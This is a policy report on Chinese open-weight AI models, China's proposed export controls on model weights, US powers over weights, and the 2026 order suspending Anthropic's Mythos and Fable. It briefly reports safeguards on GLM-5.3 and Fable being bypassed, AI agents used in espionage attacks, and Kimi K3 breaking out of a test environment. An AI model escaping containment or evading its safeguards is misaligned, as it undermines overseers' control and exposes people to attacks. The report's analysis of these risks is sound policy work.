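A day after the launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone and noted that policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Investors became less confident that the American lead would last and questioned the billions going into data centres, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The White House accused Moonshot of obtaining chips illegally and copying American models. Yet in August it told American companies that its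 voluntary safety tests wouldn't cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models.

Price explains some of the alarm. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. K3's cost $11.91 to build and Fable 5's cost $48.99. For a business that needs such a site, which model is better at research mathematics may not matter.

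The Beijing municipal government was more restrained than Axios. Its notice of the launch (2026) called K3's overall intelligence "close to" that of the leading closed models.

### How much computing China uses

Chinese developers look much further behind when measured by training compute. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk (2026). That is a fifth of the compute threshold in China's draft export rules. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about the same amount, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times as much as the largest Chinese runs.

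However, developers have learned to get far more capability out of the same amount of compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 on Epoch's index, though it used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third of GPT-4's total. It came within two points of GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier and probably used eleven times as much compute. ChinaTalk adds that counting FLOP makes mixture-of-experts models look weaker than they are.

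A shortage of compute still hurts a developer after the main training run, because running experiments and serving paying customers also require chips. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a lack of advanced chips and memory holds China back. Qian thinks China's plentiful electricity can't make up for this lack, and that its advantages in talent and data are mostly illusory.

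### Why is the gap so small?

The explanation most flattering to the Chinese laboratories is that they are efficient. Moonshot says K3 uses scale about 2.5 times better than Kimi K2 and, as SemiAnalysis notes, activates only 16 of its 896 sub-networks at a time. The efficiency figure is Moonshot's own, but the company has published the weights and a technical report, so outsiders can check much of the design.

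American officials and companies give more weight to distillation. On 23 April 2026 the White House science office accused entities based in China of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models, according to HuffPost Greece's *CrowdStrike*. Anthropic similarly alleged that Moonshot and other laboratories had collected millions of exchanges with its models to use as training data. In July the science office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot by name. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

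The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so much weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If the models it learned from usually refused to help with hacking, K3 would have had few good examples to copy. But K3 could also be weak at hacking because Moonshot put little effort into training that skill, so the weakness doesn't prove the accusation of distillation.

Kratsios also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring Blackwell chips, Nvidia's most advanced. How many the government thinks it has is unclear. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a substantial part of its capacity. A rough calculation shows what that many chips can do. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's older H100, then a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP takes

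(2 × 10²⁵) / (20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

So a company with those chips could carry out one of China's largest training runs in about a month without any other chips. This doesn't show that Moonshot has no smuggled chips, or that its access to the 20,000 was lawful.

Which explanation is right matters for the prediction, because a laboratory that depends on copying will find it hard to overtake the models it copies, while one with better methods might overtake them. The explanations were partly tested in the autumn of 2026, when the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through Asian data centres and Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation. Z.ai then reportedly delayed releases for lack of chips, which suggests that access to foreign hardware mattered a good deal, at least for that company.

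People on both sides have reasons to exaggerate. Lambert warns in Interconnects that many people who play down the best open models have a clear incentive to. Qian sees the opposite problem in Washington, where fear of losing a race leads people to seize on any sign that China is catching up.

### Misuse of open models

Some open models are already dangerous enough to matter, even though they are not the best in the world. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete software attacks by itself and that simple techniques usually got past its safeguards. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Ament, Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI (2026) also found, in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, that GLM-5.3 could attack recent versions of the Firefox browser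 for about $1,000 in computing costs.

Real attacks also provide evidence. In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group got into nine of them. The agents ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The techniques were familiar, and a human chose the targets and intervened at important points, so the AI mainly added speed and scale.

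It is hard to tell how much open weights contributed, because the attackers' software can also connect to hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Other Chinese hackers have used ChatGPT and Claude. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 told Bloomberg that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap, fairly capable and weakly guarded. As of August, TeamT5 had seen no attack using Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The most capable open model may therefore not be the one that does the most harm.

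Models can also cause trouble without a malicious user. Ding and Anderson reported that K3 broke out of a test environment at AISI, though it didn't try to breach other companies' websites. They add that Tencent, like Moonshot, reduced its newest model's hacking abilities before release. As this becomes more common, tests of published weights will be a weaker guide to what Chinese developers can build.

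### Has a state-backed developer reached the frontier?

No Chinese developer has reached the frontier, if that means having the best model overall. Kimi K3 led in one skill, but closed American models were ahead of it on the broad measures. Among open-weight models, China leads the United States by about three months on Raschka's measure, but a government worried about giving away a lead would also consider closed rivals.

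K3 was a frontier model in July 2026 in the looser sense that it was among the world's few best models and good enough to compete with the others for customers. Its successor is probably further from the top.

Moonshot is also an imperfect example of a state-backed developer, because it is a private company and a friendly notice from the city of Beijing shows approval rather than control. The state could probably have stopped the release of the weights, which came 11 days after the launch, but Moonshot published them on schedule. This is some evidence that coming close to the frontier isn't enough to trigger a restriction, but we can infer little from it about what the Chinese government would do with a model that was clearly the world's best.

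The Chinese government may act before then, because its draft export rules would count a global top-ten ranking as "world-leading", and K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index at release.

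## What has China proposed, and would it stop open releases?

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on the core technology of the country's largest and best AI models, including their weights. As drafted, the controls would not stop open-weight releases. A developer would need a licence to publish a covered model's weights, but officials have promised to issue it almost immediately. However, the government could also refuse licences, and much of the procedure is still unsettled, so a few administrative decisions could make the rule much stricter.

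### How AI models reached the export list

China controls technology exports mainly through the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology have revised regularly since 2001. Recent additions mostly concerned materials. The version in force since July 2025 added technology for making battery cathodes and extracting lithium (translated by Georgetown University's CSET, 2025). ChinaTalk describes the Catalogue as a list of things other countries depend on China for, which Beijing could therefore use as leverage.

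China added AI to the Catalogue in 2020 because of TikTok. The first Trump administration had threatened to ban the app unless it sold its American business to a US company, and Beijing then listed algorithms, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A compliance guide on the legal website Mondaq identifies two entries added that August, both still in the Catalogue. One covers "AI interactive interface technology" and the other personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which TikTok's algorithm produces. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, would now need a Chinese licence to transfer that algorithm to an American buyer, but the listing had nothing to do with publishing models.

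A second sale showed officials a gap in their powers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and makes AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves). MOFCOM examined the $2 billion deal and China's state planning agency led a security review. Regulators then ordered the companies to undo the deal, but had to use their authority over investments to do so. ChinaTalk thinks the new rules would let regulators block a similar deal on export-control grounds alone, even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

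By the summer of 2026 officials were also discussing access to the models themselves. In July Reuters reported that MOFCOM had spent the previous month meeting companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, with the planning agency present. According to an account of the report in World Journal, a Chinese-language news site, they discussed limiting foreign access to closed models, some open-weight models and unreleased models. They also considered making the leak or theft of core AI technology an offence under national security law. Officials feared that the United States would use Anthropic's Mythos to find and exploit flaws in Chinese software.

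Later that month, according to UDN's summary, the Financial Times described a more specific idea in which foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through the cloud, but the government would restrict their downloads of the weights. Applied strictly, this would have ended open-weight publication of the models it covered. Some companies told officials that the harsher options would slow Chinese AI down. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* noted that the measures might go into the next revision of the Catalogue. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) listed options ranging from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

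The October draft is much milder than the plan the Financial Times described, perhaps partly because of lobbying. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, wrote that officials had begun preparing the revision in the first half of the year and had consulted leading companies. It quoted two lawyers who had compared the draft with a version from a few months earlier and found that it incorporated several of the companies' suggestions, according to *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong financial news service 經濟通. The July stories relied on anonymous sources, who may have mistaken a passing idea for a plan. But if they were right, Beijing seriously considered ending open releases of the most advanced models and then chose not to.

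### What is in force and what is still a draft

In Announcement 48, 商务部 (2026) (MOFCOM's Chinese name) proposed adding 40 technologies to the Catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power, and invited comments until 15 November. It also ordered companies to register exports of all 40 from the day of the announcement, before it had decided whether to adopt the additions.

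Registration is therefore compulsory now, and will be until the revised Catalogue takes effect. A company must register on the ministry's website before it

- transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad,
- licenses technology in China for use abroad, or
- lets a foreign entity become the owner or actual controller of technology in China.

The ministry can add cases by notice, and exports already under way on 16 October also count. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the Catalogue that came with interim registration. It thinks Beijing is collecting data on who exports what so it can make a better final decision about licences.

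Registering differs from getting a licence. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that the registration system is meant to track exports and guard against risks, and doesn't mean that the technologies are already on the list. The firm also warns companies not to rely yet on the exemptions the ministry has promised, because they are part of the draft.

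It is less clear whether a company has to register before it posts weights online. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give the licensing of model weights as an example of technology licensed for use abroad, and an open-weight release normally comes with a licence that anyone in the world can accept. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant for open releases and for code shared within a corporate group. But according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a briefing by an international law firm, it is unsettled which activities companies must register. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers to reporters, reproduced by IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site also known as ITHome.

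MOFCOM appears not to have issued a final Catalogue by 5 December 2026, three weeks after the comment period closed. The new export controls it announced on 30 November cover legged robots and belong to a separate list of goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses (IT之家, *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施*, 2026).

### Which models the draft covers

Of the 23 AI entries, six are bans and 17 are licence requirements. They cover technology as varied as memory chips, deepfake detectors and software for translating China's minority languages. Three of them cover large models themselves.

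Two of these depend on the training data. The draft would ban exports of models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service. Core data is the most sensitive class in Chinese data law and includes data bearing on national security and key parts of the economy. The next class down is "important data", which China's cyberspace regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model trained on important data would need a licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal point out that this applies even if the data never leaves China, so a company that exports only the weights can still be covered.

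A model can fall outside the important-data entry in two ways. The developer can show that the data was lawfully available to the public, or that important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. In the second case, the developer must also take security measures, keep the model from reproducing the data in its output, and show that the data didn't substantially improve the ability to develop core technology in the field concerned. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 40 billion tokens, or about 400,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. That limit seems generous, so the conditions about output and research ability will probably matter more. The harder problem is knowing which data is "important". According to the Mondaq guide, only some industries have detailed rules for this, and the car industry is furthest ahead. A developer that trains on text from all over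 the Chinese internet therefore has little guidance.

The third entry is the one that matters most for open-weight releases. It would require a licence to export the "core technology" of a model that meets any of these conditions:

- training used at least 10²⁶ FLOP,
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- its abilities are at a "globally leading level".

Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), source code, the architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. The Straits Times described the parameter test as applying to models trained on important data, but both law firms treat the parameter and data entries as separate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal adds that a model outside the data entry can still fall under the parameter entry.

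No Chinese model released by October came near the compute threshold, a figure that also appears in American rules. But ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the parameter threshold of 2 trillion, including Kimi K3 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8. It expects the next models from DeepSeek, Meituan, Xiaomi and Z.ai to exceed that threshold too, since all four companies have models near or above 1 trillion parameters. Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Developers choose how many parameters a model has, so they could also stay just under the threshold.

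"Globally leading" means among the top ten in the world on public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms. The ranking can be for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency, or how often people worldwide use the model, so a cheap, mediocre model could qualify by being popular. No ranking is official, and the existing ones often disagree.

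According to Akin, the top-ten test applies at the time of export, which gives developers an incentive to time their releases around it. If a developer publishes the weights on launch day, outsiders won't have had time to rank the model. If it offers hosted access first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot does, a ranking will probably exist, but the model might drop out of the top ten if the developer waits a few months.

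Other entries could cover a large model because of what it can do. The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and disguising it from security software, if the technology meets certain thresholds and can attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would need a licence if it meets specified benchmarks. These entries might apply only to specialised hacking tools, or also to a general model that is good at hacking. The difference matters because the promised automatic licences are only for restricted technology. If officials decided that a general model fell under the malicious-code ban, its developer could not apply for a licence.

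### How companies could still supply models abroad

MOFCOM's spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. A foreigner who uses a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface gets answers but not the technology, so the developer needs no licence. Developers also need no licence for lightweight versions that run on the user's device, although the ministry hasn't defined "lightweight". Jincheng Tongda & Neal advises companies not to assume that a model is exempt just because they market it for phones.

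Technology already in the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers, is outside the controls. A model that has not yet been released is not in the public domain, so it needs the other concession, the automatic licence. The ministry promised this licence for open-source AI technology and several other cases, including joint research that uses foreign resources. It described the process as, roughly, "export as soon as you report", according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), an article for Xinhua, the state news agency. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization would get additional help with technology for training and capacity-building.

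The table shows what this would mean for a model that falls under one of the restricted entries.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| App, website or programming interface | No licence needed |
| Lightweight version on the user's device | No licence needed |
| Weights that are already public | No licence needed |
| New open-source release | Automatic licence |
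| Developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which can be automatic |
| Weights given privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

Under the fourth and last rows, a company could give its weights to the entire world with an automatic licence, but would need an ordinary one to give them to a single bank in Singapore. The bank could still download the weights if the company published them first, so requiring an ordinary licence wouldn't keep them from foreigners. The requirement makes more sense as a way to stop a foreign company from acquiring Chinese technology that nobody else can get, as Meta tried to do with Manus.

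Officials will probably read the ministry's word for open source, *kaiyuan*, as including models whose weights alone are public, since Chinese officials and companies routinely use it that way. If they instead applied the strict definition of open source, hardly any Chinese release would qualify for an automatic licence, because developers rarely publish much more than the weights.

### Following one model through the process

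Suppose a Chinese developer has just finished a model with 2.4 trillion total parameters, of which 95 billion are active, and wants to publish the weights. This is the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. Assume that it was trained on 40 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of training compute gives

C ≈ 6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is less than a quarter of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the model falls outside the compute test. The developer would have needed to train on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning and other later training also use compute, but they would have to use more than three times as much as the main run to bring the total up to 10²⁶. An official who multiplied by total parameters instead of active ones would get 5.8 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

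The developer's weights still count as core technology because the model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which is over the 2 trillion limit, and meeting one test is enough.

To publish today under the interim rules, the developer first has to classify the model. Its parameter count is easy to establish, but the developer also has to determine whether any of the training text was core or important data, and whether the model is good enough at hacking or at working as an agent to fall under other entries. Both answers are partly guesswork for now.

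Next, the developer registers. The form asks for the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export, which make little sense for files anyone can download for free. The developer would presumably use the space for exports without a contract. Announcement 48 requires registration before export but doesn't mention waiting for approval, so on a plain reading the developer can publish once it has registered. It is unclear what happens if an official objects. MOFCOM could intervene under the Foreign Trade Law, which lets it, with the approval of the State Council (China's cabinet), temporarily ban or restrict exports of technology that isn't in the Catalogue.

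If the developer waits until the revised Catalogue takes effect, it will also need a licence, which should be automatic if the final text keeps the promise about open source. But the ministry hasn't explained what the developer must submit, how long "almost immediately" is, or on what grounds an official could remove an application from the automatic channel for a full review. The last of these matters more than any other unsettled step, because it determines whether officials must license anyone who fills in the form correctly or can block a model that worries them.

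Once the weights are online, they are in the public domain, and people abroad can copy them without Beijing's involvement. Anything the developer hasn't published is still controlled. If it published the weights but not the training code, it would need a licence to send the code to a research partner in Germany, although that licence might be automatic too.

A developer that wants to publish an improved version 1.1 of its model may have to go through the process again, because the new weights aren't public yet. Lawyers already dispute whether each software update to a machine abroad is a new export, according to the Mondaq guide, which deals with industrial machines that contain AI models. An open-weight developer that publishes corrected files every few weeks would face the same dispute.

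### What has happened since October

Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 22 October, six days after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another leading Chinese developer, had registered without difficulty and completed open-source releases and licensing abroad. This is the best evidence so far of how registration works in practice, and it suggests that companies do register open releases and that registering takes days at most.

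The report also comes from a state broadcaster's account, which published it while the government was trying to calm the industry and would be unlikely to publicize a company that had run into trouble. 經濟通 gives no details of what the two companies released. If DeepSeek released a model the size of V4-Pro, it was under both size thresholds and was a less demanding test than a new Kimi model.

Moonshot provided that harder case on 4 November, when it published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is well over the parameter limit. The comment period was still open and the registration rule was in force. Officials had twelve days to object after hosted access opened, but they let the release go ahead. They may have been more willing to do so because Moonshot left cybersecurity data out of the training.

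### Is Beijing closing its models?

Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* describes the fear the proposal caused among foreign start-ups and researchers who rely on Chinese models. They have reasons for this fear, since MOFCOM discussed restricting downloads in July, the draft explicitly lists weights, and the parameter threshold is almost exactly the size that the next generation of Chinese flagship models will be. The Straits Times expected the proposal to hamper development for this reason.

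The releases in October and November make it unlikely that Beijing has already decided to close its models. If it had, it would hardly have allowed the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro during its own consultation or written an exemption for open releases. ChinaTalk points out that companies may even publish faster until the final rule arrives, since anything they release before then will already be public.

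Thorbecke thinks Beijing is leaving the flow of models alone for now while "making clear that it can" shut it off. This fits how China has used the Catalogue for rare earths and battery materials. HK01's *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a Hong Kong commentary, welcomes the draft on similar grounds. It argues that China is at or near the front in most of the listed technologies, that the state is now protecting them as strategic assets, and that they give Beijing bargaining power when Washington restricts chips.

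The draft would make Beijing's power to limit open releases much easier to use, and easier to use quietly. Beijing already had that power, as Graham Webster noted in July in his newsletter, Here It Comes, and the provision for temporary bans supports this. But a temporary ban needs the State Council's approval and would look like an emergency. Under the revised Catalogue, MOFCOM could slow down a single release by asking the developer a few more questions about its application. It would also have months of registrations showing which companies export which models and how.

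The Chinese government says it is protecting openness by drawing clear boundaries. The ministry insists that most AI technology will remain free to export, and Yuyuan Tantian observed that officials had said more about what they would leave alone than about what they would control. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who expect no harm to international exchange. These are interested parties, but companies do gain something from the draft. Until October, a developer that published a frontier model had no written assurance that the government approved. A published list of exemptions is harder to withdraw than an unwritten policy, particularly after Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai in favour of open source.

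The boundaries are not very clear, though. A company can count its model's parameters, but it can't be sure whether it has used important data or whether some platform ranks the model ninth for training efficiency. These vague tests restrict almost any good model, which leaves its developer dependent on the exemption. The vagueness is more useful to a government that wants discretion over releases than to one that mainly wants to reassure companies.

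The second reading seems the most likely, though there is a good deal of truth in the third. Beijing can sincerely want open releases to continue in 2027 and still want the power to stop one. The final Catalogue should help show how much weight it gives each aim. If the Catalogue requires officials to issue the automatic licence whenever a release meets fixed conditions, the government will have limited its own power to block releases to some extent. If it drops open source from the list of automatic licences, or lets officials decide case by case, developers will have much less assurance that they can release their models.

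### What the timing suggests

The simplest version of the prediction is that a state restricts its models once they lead. China began drafting these rules in the first half of 2026, before Kimi K3 existed and when the best Chinese models were several months behind the best American ones. They were still behind in October. China therefore began its legal preparations earlier than this version predicts, and it hasn't imposed the restriction.

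A government that expects its developers to lead eventually would want the rules in place beforehand, because it can't recall weights after a release. The top-ten test fits this explanation, since a state that cared only about protecting first place would not need to control the tenth-best model. The Financial Times' sources also thought the July proposals reflected growing confidence that China already led in parts of AI. If officials agree, they may restrict releases before a Chinese model beats every American one.

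But the draft doesn't look much like an attempt to keep a lead in capability, because foreigners could still use the best Chinese models through hosted services without limit, and anyone could download the open ones. It would most firmly restrict the private transfer of technology, whether through a sale, a takeover or a contract with one customer. ChinaTalk classes the frontier-model entry as mainly protecting intellectual property and the hacking entries as mainly protecting state security. It adds that Xi sees the two as connected, and that he told officials in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

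The hacking entries fit the rival explanation, that governments restrict models because they are dangerous. The ministry justified the entries by citing the risk that non-state groups could attack infrastructure and government systems, and they don't depend on China being ahead. If Beijing blocks an open release in the next year or so, the target seems more likely to be a model that is unusually good at hacking than one that merely tops a general ranking.

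American actions probably also affected the timing. The meetings Reuters described took place around the time of Washington's June controls on Mythos, and attendees discussed the model. Some of the drafting may have started earlier, possibly because of the foreign takeover of Manus. Mythos's capabilities, the American controls and the takeover would each have given Beijing a reason to act while its own developers were still behind.

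## What powers does the United States have over model weights?

As of December 2026, the United States has no export control in force specifically for model weights. From January 2025 to November 2026, the regulations contained one such entry, but it covered only unpublished weights and the government never enforced it. The government can still act quickly against a single company. In June 2026, it made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours. Many lawyers doubted the legal theory behind this action because Anthropic's customers used the models without receiving the weights. The theory would be stronger against a developer about to transfer its weights, but an exclusion for published material might protect a developer that makes them available to everyone.

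### How export controls could reach weights

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department power over exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose, so BIS could control exports of model weights in more than one way.

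The most thorough way to control model weights is to put them on the Commerce Control List, because a listing binds every exporter. Each entry on the list has a classification number, and the one for model weights was 4E091 (4 for computers, E for technology). BIS can also list an item quickly, because the Act exempts export-control rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and invite comments first. BIS used this exemption for its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which created 4E091.

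Most unlisted items need no licence, but end-use rules restrict them when the exporter knows they will serve a forbidden purpose, such as making chemical weapons or helping certain countries' military intelligence services. These rules work best when the exporter can identify the customer. A developer that posts weights online doesn't know who will download them, though it can be fairly sure that foreign intelligence services will.

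The Act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, so the department doesn't have to wait for a finished rule.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, which takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to exporters of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers who may be involved in weapons programmes. The government doesn't publish the letters, and broader public restrictions often follow. If an American developer announced that it would publish a worrying model next week, a letter would be the obvious tool, since even a rule issued quickly takes time to write.

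### The one rule written for weights

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, and to monitor the risks instead. BIS followed this advice six months later in the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developer had published those weights.

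BIS worried that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of everything a model could do, so it said it would normally refuse licence applications. But companies from 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive the weights without a licence if they met security conditions. BIS left out smaller models because their weights were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

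BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored while letting foreigners keep using the models through apps and programming interfaces, so the rule placed no new limits on hosted access. It also exempted the foreign staff of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement.

The rule didn't cover open models, but they affected which closed models needed a licence. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model that was worse than one they could download. It therefore exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model. For example, if matching the best open model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it was well over the basic threshold.

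The rule also let people retrain published models without bringing the results under control. They could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was more. In the same example the allowance would be

0.25 × (3 × 10²⁶) = 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A strong open release by anyone, even a Chinese company, would therefore have loosened the controls on American companies' closed models.

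BIS's reasons for exempting open weights are some of the best official evidence for the prediction. BIS noted that the most advanced open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, and that it knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It concluded that the benefits of publication, including safety research by small independent groups and translation software built by small companies, outweighed the risks "for now". An official who accepted this reasoning would have to reconsider the exemption once an open model caught up with the frontier. However, the administration that gave these reasons left office within a week.

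The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. It objected that the rule stifled innovation and burdened companies, not that it was too lenient toward open models. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But the announcement didn't repeal the rule, so 4E091 remained in the regulations, and the law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan supported openness more strongly than NTIA had. It said that the choice between an open and a closed release was fundamentally the developer's, and that the government should create a supportive environment for open models.

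BIS formally repealed 4E091 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule it filed on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. Most of the rule concerns foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the repeal. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also removes a companion provision, which had extended the control to closed weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology. Neither law firm mentions any new control on weights to replace them.

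BIS could bring the entry back with another rule, again without a comment period, and could leave out the exemption for open weights. A developer would then have to rely on a broader exclusion that long predates the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Does the published exclusion protect a first release?

Section 734.7 of the regulations excludes published technology and software from export controls. Material counts as published once the public can get it and pass it on without restrictions, for example from a public website. Weights that anyone can download and share clearly qualify. It is less clear whether weights qualify if the developer approves each download or forbids recipients to share the files.

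A model whose weights are not yet public is a harder case. On a strict reading, the exclusion protects only what is already public, so until the upload the weights are ordinary unpublished technology and BIS can require a licence to export them. BIS has also long treated making software available for download abroad as an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On this reading, a developer that published the weights without a required licence would break the law, even though the files would be free of controls once they were public. The reading makes some practical sense, because otherwise a company could escape any licence requirement by putting its secrets online.

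On a more generous reading, publishing and exporting are the same act, so the exclusion covers both. BIS's practice supports this. For years BIS told researchers in its guidance that they didn't need a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal, because the regulations didn't cover technology that the transaction itself made public. In the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS said its general practice was not to require a licence for open-weight models, and wrote of letting developers publish weights "without a license". It must have meant first releases, because developers don't need permission to publish weights that are already public.

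The generous reading of the current rules seems more accurate. But BIS wrote the exclusion and can change it. It has already made an exception that keeps certain computer files for making guns under export controls even when someone posts them online. It could write a similar exception for frontier weights in a few sentences, though developers would surely challenge it on free-speech grounds.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

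On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Mythos 5 was the more dangerous if misused, and Fable 5 was a version with extra safeguards for the general public. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

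The government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that other companies' public models could do the same things. It argued that if the government held every developer to this standard, new frontier releases would essentially stop. It also complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

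Some observers suspected that the order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, and the two were still in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models that were about as good at hacking. This makes it hard to treat the order as evidence of general policy. Officials may have been guarding a strategic asset or reacting to a danger, but they may also have been treating Anthropic more harshly than they would a competitor.

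The government began to ease its restrictions two weeks later. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, covered organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It didn't lift the restrictions on Fable, so the model with fewer safeguards became available again first. Limiting access to vetted users reduces some of the risks that safeguards address when a model is open to the public.

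On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick announced the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute required Anthropic to get the government's approval before selling a model, but a letter in effect imposed that requirement for 18 days.

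### Is using a hosted model an export?

Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found that Commerce had relied on two provisions, the power to set interim controls on emerging technology and the end-use rule on military intelligence. The end-use rule applies to only some countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered people from every foreign country. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

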